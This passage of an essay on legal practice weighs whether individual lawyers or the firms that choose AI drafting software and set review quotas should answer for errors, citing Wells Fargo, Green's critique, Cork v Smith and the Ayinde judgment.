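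One argument for personal responsibility is that software has no legal personality, so no one can strike it off or make it pay compensation. If no named lawyer were answerable, the client might have to pursue a software company with which she has no contract. A lawyer who could lose her licence also has a reason to refuse an impossible quota, and her professional duties give her grounds to do so. But that protection has limits. At Wells Fargo, a manager who tried to check affidavits properly was overruled within days.

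Green was writing about governments, which often ask officials to second-guess predictions that nobody can yet verify. A conveyancer can usually check a document against the title register, and the three solicitors in *Cork v Smith* could have read the rule in a few minutes, so holding them responsible doesn't demand the impossible. Green's criticism has more force when a reviewer has only the AI's draft, or four seconds for each file. In those conditions, the people who chose the software and set the quota are the ones who could have prevented the error. The SRA's duties on firms and the *Ayinde* judgment's demands on managing partners already allow a regulator or court to hold those people to account, but naming an individual on each document makes it easier to hold only the signer responsible.
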